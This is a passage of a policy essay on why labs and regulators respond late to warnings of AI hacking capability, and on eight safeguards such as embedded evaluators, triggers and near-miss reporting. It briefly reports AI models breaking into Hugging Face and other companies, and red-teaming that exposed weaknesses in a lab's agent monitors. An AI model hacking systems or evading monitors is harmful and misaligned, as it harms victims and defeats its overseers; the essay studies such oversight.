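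Betts was also skeptical of the obvious remedies. An agency that warns more readily will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and the people it warns will learn to discount its warnings. In the spring of 1973, Israel mobilized at considerable expense against an Egyptian attack that did not come, and it was slower to mobilize before the real attack that October.

Financial regulators in 2025 were in a similar position. Michaud said European regulators had spent several years on cyber threats, which grew after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and had also been assessing the risks from quantum computing. AI was one more plausible danger on their list, and a doubling time doesn't show when anything will go wrong. Bailey said in April that regulators who make rules too early may miss the target or distort how the technology develops, but may lose control if they wait too long.

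Betts studied mostly failures, so his evidence has selection bias. His argument makes a late reaction unsurprising, but it doesn't excuse failing to take precautions that would have been worthwhile even if the warning proved false. For example, banks should install security updates promptly whether or not AI improves.

### How one announcement changed the agenda

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, helps explain why officials acted in April and not in February. Kingdon interviewed people working on health and transportation policy in Washington over four years. He concluded that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely separately, and that governments act when the three come together. A dramatic event can create a short opening, which Kingdon called a *policy window*, for people to push through a solution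 they already have.

The Mythos announcement was the kind of event that prompts governments to act. It had a name and a date, and a company was declining to sell its own product because of what the product could do. The 500 flaws that Opus 4.6 found may have been just as informative about the trend, but they didn't lead to a meeting of bank chiefs, as the announcement did.

Kingdon's account also predicts that governments will respond faster when they already have a policy ready. Regulators already had rules about security updates and recovery from attacks, so they could reissue them within weeks, but they had nothing ready for deciding who should get access to a dangerous model that a foreign company was withholding. In April an Anthropic executive said British financial institutions would get Mythos the following week, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within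 days*. At the end of May, Bailey said access for UK banks had still not been worked out (Kutler and Weldon (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos*).

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed subjects such as nuclear power, pesticides and smoking over decades, using press coverage and congressional hearings to measure attention. Policy usually stayed stable for years while a small group of specialists controlled it, then changed abruptly when outsiders began to see the subject differently, a pattern they called *punctuated equilibrium*. In April, AI hacking went from a technical matter for security departments to a question of financial stability, which central bank governors handle themselves.

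Limited attention alone can make governments react late, even when the danger grows smoothly. At the rate AISI gave in February, the tasks AI could complete were getting about 16% longer each month. No single month's increase would justify an emergency meeting, but at that rate the tasks become ten times longer in under 16 months. Officials who respond only to a tenfold change will do nothing for more than a year and then have to catch up all at once.

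The theory fits April well, but it is broad enough to fit most late reactions, and no one could have used it to predict when this one would come. "Neglect" is also too strong a word for agencies that had been publishing assessments and planning tests. They had specialists working on the problem, but their leaders had not made it a priority.

### Whether the alarm was exaggerated

The security expert Bruce Schneier called the Mythos episode "very much a PR play by Anthropic, and it worked". He noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced some of Mythos's discoveries with older, cheaper models, though he acknowledged that finding a flaw is different from turning it into a working attack. Horne said the new models were "not finding new attacks" and that AI was not currently a national security threat. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, compared Mythos to a soccer striker who scores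 freely against an empty net but hasn't yet faced a great goalkeeper.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at exploiting known flaws (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months). Its advantage at finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so much of the rise may have come from more searching. In curl, widely used software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

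The skeptics' best evidence is that cheaper models could already find many of these flaws. If that is right, attackers had access to much of this ability before April and officials should have worried sooner, which strengthens the case that governments were late.

Fears of immediate harm to banks had less support. Bailey wrote in July that people seemed to have used the models mainly for defense so far, and that even the best ones still struggled to work reliably and covertly in demanding real-world conditions. He warned that these limits might not last. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and in December AISI reported that two newer models had beaten its hardened network. The April warnings were right about where the models' abilities were heading, although they were early about the harm to banks. Banks that took them seriously gained several months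 to prepare.

### Whether the attention lasted

US policy changed a great deal in under ten weeks. The June 12 order barred all foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and its more restricted version, Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer. The Commerce Department began easing the order on June 26 and lifted it on June 30, subject to negotiated conditions. Kutler and Weldon report that by then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to let the department's AI center review their models. OpenAI also needed clearance for a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol. Altman said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

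President Trump's public position was less steady. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). Less than three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, October 2026). In November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

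These remarks don't reliably show whether the government was still paying attention, since the June restrictions came before the "hoax" comment. Baumgartner and Jones suggest that new agencies and rules are a better measure. They found that a burst of attention often produces institutions that keep shaping policy after the public has lost interest. A task force could become such an institution if it gets staff, money and authority.

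Britain's response was steadier but slow to produce new rules. In his July letter, Bailey wrote that the Bank's future stress tests would probably need to put more weight on attacks that disrupt many companies at once. The Bank was considering whether critical services should have a backup facility that could provide a minimum level of service, and was preparing a consultation on managing cyber risk. Eight weeks after the letter, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that beat AISI's hardened network.

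## What labs, evaluators and governments can do, and the evidence for it

A warning has an effect only if it gets through all five steps, from noticing to acting. If each step independently works 80% of the time, a warning leads to a response only 33% of the time (0.8^5). Making one step perfect raises that to 41%, while making all five 95% reliable raises it to 77%. An organization therefore needs several safeguards that strengthen different steps. Eight safeguards have at least some evidence, though most of it comes from banks, factories and psychology experiments, not from AI companies.

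### Outsiders with inside access

Outside evaluators have mostly tested AI models shortly before release, through the same kind of connection customers use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. In an *embedded assessment*, evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to its systems, documents and staff. This mainly helps the company notice and interpret capability shifts, because outsiders can check things no employee is assigned to check and don't share the company's information filters.

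In the first trial, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). A second assessment, at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, was more limited. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had six days, could not query the model involved, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

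Outsiders can also find errors just by reading a lab's reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no".

Companies used to have more control over what evaluators published. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of METR's work on Mythos 5.1, and it could have vetoed Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but didn't. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the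 team with equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and say where they affected the conclusions. The public had no way to check METR's judgment, but it was better than the company's word alone because METR had seen the evidence.

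In mid-November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyze what happens inside models during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

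| Assessment | What evaluators can see | What the company can do to the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR on Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | The model for 10 working days, benchmark scores and one interview | Review and edit it |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal records and staff, but no use of unreleased models | Redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
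| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from December 2026 | A handful of models and selected tests | Request redactions and keep out all results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that OpenAI's program falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. He also quotes a significant limit on Apollo, which cannot publish information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. At Nokia, researchers learned through interviews that managers had been hiding bad news.

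One of Transluce's terms is particularly valuable because it gives directors a source of information that doesn't depend on executives. Under it, Transluce's complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. Two directors had no such source when they learned about ChatGPT from social media.

Bank supervision has a longer track record. The economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) used American supervisors' time records to compare similar banks that received different amounts of attention. The banks that received more attention made safer loans and were less volatile, but grew just as fast and were just as profitable. Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks, but even they can fail to get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved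 warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that AI assessments, too, may achieve little if they don't influence decisions.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and access that Anthropic can revoke. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that this kind of dependence makes auditors more lenient. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) had some factories audited by randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a common fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories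 cut their pollution. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, which removes one source of pressure, but AI companies still choose their evaluators.

The cost is small for a leading lab. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people over 11 weeks. The bigger concern is that secrets could leak. That risk justifies some redactions, but companies can also use it as an excuse for others.

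### Triggers and withdrawn commitments

A *trigger* is a measurable result that an organization commits in advance to answer with a specific action. Triggers help organizations value evidence properly and act on it, because people argue about what a result would mean before anyone knows whose product it will delay. Google could have set one in 2021 by deciding what it would do with LaMDA if a rival released a chatbot.

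Plans of this kind work for individuals. The psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of "if X happens, I will do Y" plans and found that making such plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. These results may not carry over to organizations, which can face pressure from shareholders and competitors.

A closer comparison is American banking law, which since 1991 has required regulators to take increasingly severe action as a bank's capital falls through fixed levels. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the results in 2011, after the financial crisis, and found that every bank that went through this process because of falling capital and then failed still caused the deposit insurance fund a loss. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks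 that had not gone through the process. The triggers were legally binding, but they came late because capital falls after a bank's loans have already gone bad, so a trigger needs to be based on a measure that changes earlier.

Anthropic's safety framework shows that a developer can abandon a voluntary trigger once keeping to it looks too burdensome. In September 2023 the company promised to pause training or delay release if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That argument has merit, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023.

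The triggers that remain depend on measurements that can be disputed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. The disagreement seems to have been about whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a best estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

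An estimate just under a threshold is a poor basis for a company to decide alone that no action is needed, though it isn't evidence of manipulation. A better rule would treat a threshold as crossed unless the company can show that it hasn't been. Such a rule matters more as tests become less informative, and Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as getting harder to measure.

Companies can also move a threshold as models approach it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists revised thresholds for automating AI research and for developing biological and chemical weapons. Revisions can be improvements, since the first version of any threshold is partly guesswork. Companies could let readers judge each revision by publishing the old wording beside the new, with an outside evaluator's opinion on whether current models would have crossed the old threshold.

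Rules that trigger a minor action are likely to last longer than rules that trigger a pause. A company loses little by telling the government about a result, repeating a test with a larger budget or inviting an evaluator in, so it has less reason to drop the rule when competition intensifies.

### A named owner for results that fit no team

Nobody at Microsoft had the job of answering Nadella's question about what OpenAI's research meant. To ensure that surprising results are interpreted as well as noticed, an organization could give that job to one senior person. This person would receive every surprising result that falls outside the teams' responsibilities and have two weeks to answer three questions in writing: what would follow if the method worked elsewhere, who else needs to know, and what small test would settle the doubt. They would also need a budget to run that test without asking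 a division for money.

Charnock and colleagues similarly recommend that each developer make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings of embedded assessments and overseeing the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board. Anthropic already has a responsible scaling officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish, who in November publicly accepted many of METR's conclusions.

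The psychological case for a single owner comes from research on bystanders. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard another participant apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Later research found the effect weaker in obviously dangerous emergencies, but an ambiguous research result sent to a dozen executives is much more like the cases where the effect is strong.

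Evidence from organizations is thinner. Since 2016, British banks have had to assign each important responsibility to a named senior manager, who can be held to account if something goes wrong. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, most firms said the rule had improved behavior, but they had good reason to praise it because their regulator was asking.

Appointing an owner costs one salary and a modest budget. The arrangement fails if the owner lacks the rank to be heard, or if everyone else stops paying attention to unusual results because they consider them the owner's job. It can also leave the organization dependent on one person's judgment about which results matter. If Hassabis had been the owner for language models in 2018, he would have told Google that text was unlikely to lead anywhere.

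### Extending the trend unless someone argues against it

Forecasters who expected AI progress to slow have usually been less accurate than a simple extrapolation of the trend. An organization can therefore start every plan from the trend and require anyone who uses a different number to write down the reason, the date and the result that would prove them wrong. This corrects errors in how the organization interprets evidence, and it leaves a record of what people predicted that they cannot revise in hindsight.

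Good evidence for the rule comes from business forecasting. Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies where managers could adjust a computer's predictions of demand. Large adjustments tended to help, probably because managers made them when they had information the computer didn't. Small adjustments often made the forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones. In an earlier experiment by Goodwin (2000), people had to say that they wanted to change a statistical forecast and give a reason. They made fewer harmful changes, without becoming noticeably less willing to make useful ones.

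Applying the rule takes a few hours per forecast, but trends can change pace. Brinsa reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. If the main estimate is right, a planner who extended the old trend in October 2025 would have expected about half the progress that occurred over the following year. A planner should therefore state when the chosen trend begins, calculate a second forecast from a more recent starting date, and prepare for the earlier of the two forecast dates.

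### Prediction markets inside companies

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, say $1, if an event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests that traders collectively think the event has about a 30% chance. Inside a company, a market can restore the flow of information from people who know something to people who make decisions. At Nokia, for example, a middle manager who was afraid to tell the chairman that the touch-screen phone would be late could have bet on the delay instead.

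Hewlett-Packard tried internal prediction markets in the late 1990s, with small groups of employees trading on future sales. The market's forecast was more accurate than the official one in six of eight cases. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015) studied much larger markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. The markets were more accurate than the experts at all three companies, with a mean squared error up to 25% lower. Traders with more experience and better records helped correct the others' mistakes.

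The most notable bias was at Google, where traders overrated outcomes that were good for the company. Cowgill, Zitzewitz and Justin Wolfers found in an earlier study that this optimism was stronger among new employees and on days when Google's share price rose. People who sat within a few feet of one another also tended to trade alike, so hundreds of traders may have held far fewer independent opinions. This optimism would do the most damage on questions such as "Will a rival release a popular chatbot before we do?"

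Such markets are cheap to run, because employees will trade for small prizes and the pleasure of being right. Getting executives to use them is harder. Google's first market, started in 2005, eventually closed. Employees launched another in 2020 that attracted thousands of users, but Google still underestimated the chance that someone else would release a chatbot first. Executives can use a market price to estimate how likely an event is, but they still have to decide how much it matters.

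### Real dissenters, assigned critics and red teams

Many organizations appoint a *devil's advocate*, someone whose job is to argue against the favored view. In theory, this corrects errors in how the organization interprets evidence. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that decision-makers did better with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone.

Real disagreement works even better than assigned disagreement. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups in which someone played the part, even when the devil's advocate was known to believe the assigned position. In a related experiment, role-played dissent led people to think of more reasons for what they already believed. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) found that among managers and other employees, real disagreement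 did more than an assigned critic to make groups look for evidence against the option they preferred.

These experiments lasted hours and involved people who would never have to work together again. A real dissenter in a company may lose a promotion, so companies need to find and protect people who already disagree. In January 2018, Microsoft could have invited Sutskever to explain why large experiments mattered and had its own engineers question him. An assigned critic would probably have repeated the objections that Scott and Shum had already made.

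A *red team* has an advantage over a critic because it tries to break something instead of arguing that it could break. When a METR employee got past Anthropic's monitors, nobody had to be persuaded that the monitors had weaknesses. Red teams are therefore most useful where a test can settle the question.

A review group chosen for its views may overcorrect. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside hawks, known as Team B, reassess its estimates of Soviet military power. The panel found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a new kind of submarine detector, and suggested that the lack of evidence might mean it had deployed one secretly. Betts, who studied failures of military warning, doubted the value of permanent devil's advocates, because colleagues learn to treat their objections as routine.

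### Separate units for new technology

When an organization understands a new technology but its budget and habits favor the old one, it can set up a separate unit to fund and act on the new one. In *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman examined 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation. A quarter of the projects run through existing departments succeeded. None succeeded when run by teams drawn from several departments or by teams with little support from management. More than 90% succeeded when run by a separate unit that had its own processes and culture and whose head belonged to the same senior team as the managers of the old business.

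The gap is large, but companies did not choose these structures at random. Executives who give a project its own unit and representation in senior management probably already believe in it, and so give it more money. O'Reilly and Tushman also knew how each company was organized when they judged success. Projects that changed structure partway through are more informative, and most of those that moved to the connected design improved afterward.

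It is essential that senior leaders connect a separate unit to the rest of the organization. *USA Today* ran its website as a separate operation in the 1990s, but the site had little contact with the newspaper and struggled to get resources. In 2000 the publisher kept the units separate but made their leaders work together, replacing executives who wouldn't and tying bonuses to shared goals.

A separate unit can also develop its own filters. DeepMind had money, independence and excellent researchers, and it still underrated language models. Separation protects a new idea from the old business, but it can't ensure that the idea is the right one. It also duplicates staff and equipment, which is a serious expense when chips are scarce.

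### Reporting near misses

On December 1, 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the hill. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

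The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, looks for patterns and sends out alerts. NASA runs the system because it has no power to punish pilots. The aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within 10 days. The system has received more than two million reports. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but nobody can say how much the reports contributed, because aircraft, training and navigation improved at the same time.

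Reporting helps people notice problems they would otherwise miss, and it may also keep them from taking reassurance from lucky outcomes. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of a spacecraft mission. Participants rated the manager nearly as highly when the mission had escaped disaster by chance as when it had simply succeeded. Engineers made a similar mistake for years when shuttle flights ended safely despite damaged O-rings.

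Anthropic searched for break-ins by its own models after OpenAI disclosed one, which shows how useful sharing such information can be. If Google already knew in May that Gemini had hacked three companies, a confidential alert could have prompted Anthropic to check two months sooner.

Aviation's reporting method doesn't fully transfer to AI. A pilot usually knows when something went wrong, but nobody at Anthropic read the transcript of the January incident until August. An AI reporting system therefore also needs automated searches of test records. Reporting also carries a financial risk, so companies will want assurance that their reports can't reach a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer.

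### A rising hacking score in three organizations

Suppose that in January the best AI model has a hacking time horizon of 10 hours, and that horizons double every four months. The finance ministry believes that unprepared banks would be in serious danger once attackers had a 40-hour model. On trend, that will happen in September. Banks need six months to prepare, so waiting for a 40-hour score would be much too late. The trigger has to allow for growth during the preparation:

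trigger = danger level / 2^(L/d)

Here L is the time needed to prepare and d is the doubling time. If L is six months and d is four months, the trigger is 14 hours. If the doubling time is really three months, the trigger is 10 hours, and the ministry should already be acting in January.

In March, a lab's unreleased model scores 14 hours, and the result goes to the named owner that day. This meets the trigger, so the owner must tell the evaluator and the ministry, restrict the model's use for hacking, and repeat the test with a much larger token budget. Outsiders working inside the lab check whether the first test stopped the model too early. One manager, who thinks progress will stall at 20 hours, can argue this in writing, but September remains the planning date unless the owner accepts the argument.

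The evaluator tells the public when the trend reaches 40 hours, as well as the latest score. It also starts building a harder test immediately. If this takes five months, as Zero Energy did, the test will be ready in August.

At the ministry, a named official sends banks a bulletin that staff drafted the year before. It gives much the same advice as the Canadian regulator gave in April 2026. The official doesn't have to convince a minister that AI is dangerous, because the minister approved the trigger and the bulletin when neither was urgent.

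The response could still stall in several places. The lab might treat the score as a commercial secret. Evaluators working under terms like Transluce's at OpenAI could report the result to the board's committee but not to the public, because the model is internal. If the banks didn't learn of the result until the model's release three months later, they would lose half their preparation time. The evaluator might have suspended its riskiest tests, as AISI did last summer. The banks might not fully follow the bulletin, as happened with earlier ones, unless the regulator inspects them. And if nothing happens in September, the ministry's next warning will get less attention, even if the first was a sensible precaution.

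### When somebody else pays for the harm

All of these safeguards can work as designed and still produce too little caution, because the organization that decides often doesn't pay for the harm. If it bears only a share s of the damage H, the rule for long shots gives it a higher threshold for paying the cost C of a precaution:

p > C / (s × H)

Suppose a precaution costs a lab $10 million and would prevent an attack that does $1 billion of damage, mostly to other companies. The precaution is worth taking for society if the chance of the attack is above 1%. But if the lab would bear only 5% of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, the precaution is worth taking for the lab only if the chance is above 20%. At a 10% chance, the lab would skip it, even though the expected damage is ten times the cost of the precaution.

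Competition makes this worse. If a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model anyway, delaying a release might prevent only a tenth of the damage. The threshold for delaying then rises to 10% for society and 200% for the lab, so even certain disaster would not justify the delay to a lab that counted only its own gains and losses. Well-intentioned labs can delay anyway for a while, but a promise to pause alone will always be hard to keep. Pausing would prevent much more of the harm if a rule bound every leading developer.

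Governments and evaluators have a similar problem. A ministry doesn't lose money when criminals empty somebody's bank account, but its officials will be blamed for a false alarm. An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome finding may lose access to a lab's models, while other people suffer most of the harm from a danger it fails to report.

Making companies liable for damage gives them more reason to take care, but only up to a point. The legal scholar Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that a company takes too little care when it could cause more damage than it can afford to pay for, because bankruptcy caps its losses. Compulsory insurance can help if insurers charge careless companies more. In 1995 Michigan stopped using a public fund to pay for leaks from underground fuel tanks, so owners had to buy private insurance priced by risk, while neighboring Illinois kept its fund. Haitao Yin and colleagues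 (2011) estimated that the change reduced leaks in Michigan by more than 20%.

Insurers had decades of data on fuel tanks but have very little on AI agents, whose abilities change within months. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout et al., 2026) argues that insuring agents at scale will require shared industry systems for pricing and managing the risk. Until those exist, governments could raise s more directly by fining labs that cross a trigger without taking the action they promised.

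### The eight safeguards compared

Naming an owner and making a trend forecast by default take so little effort that weak evidence is enough to justify trying them. Embedding outsiders and setting up separate units take more effort, and how well they work depends heavily on the terms of the arrangement.

| Safeguard | Main steps repaired | Evidence | Cost | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
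| Outsiders with inside access | Noticing, interpreting | Good in banking, promising pilots in AI | A few staff, and some risk to secrets | The company redacts the evidence or ignores the findings |
| Triggers | Valuing, acting | Good for individuals, mixed for banks | Low to write, high if the action is a pause | The measure moves too late, or the company repeals the rule |
| Named owner | Noticing, interpreting | Indirect, mostly from bystander experiments | One salary and a small budget | The owner lacks rank or becomes the only filter |
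| Trend as default forecast | Interpreting | Good in business forecasting and recent AI forecasts | A few hours per forecast | The trend bends |
| Prediction markets | Interpreting | Good on accuracy, weak on changing decisions | Low | Traders are too optimistic, or executives ignore the price |
| Dissenters and red teams | Interpreting | Experiments favor real dissent over role-play | Staff time, and a career risk for dissenters | Criticism becomes a ritual, or critics exaggerate |
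| Separate units | Funding, acting | Large differences, but companies chose the structures | Duplicate staff and equipment | The unit is isolated or backs the wrong idea |
| Near-miss reporting | Noticing | Long use in aviation, with no clean measure of its effect | Moderate, plus legal protection | Nobody recognizes the near miss or dares to report it |
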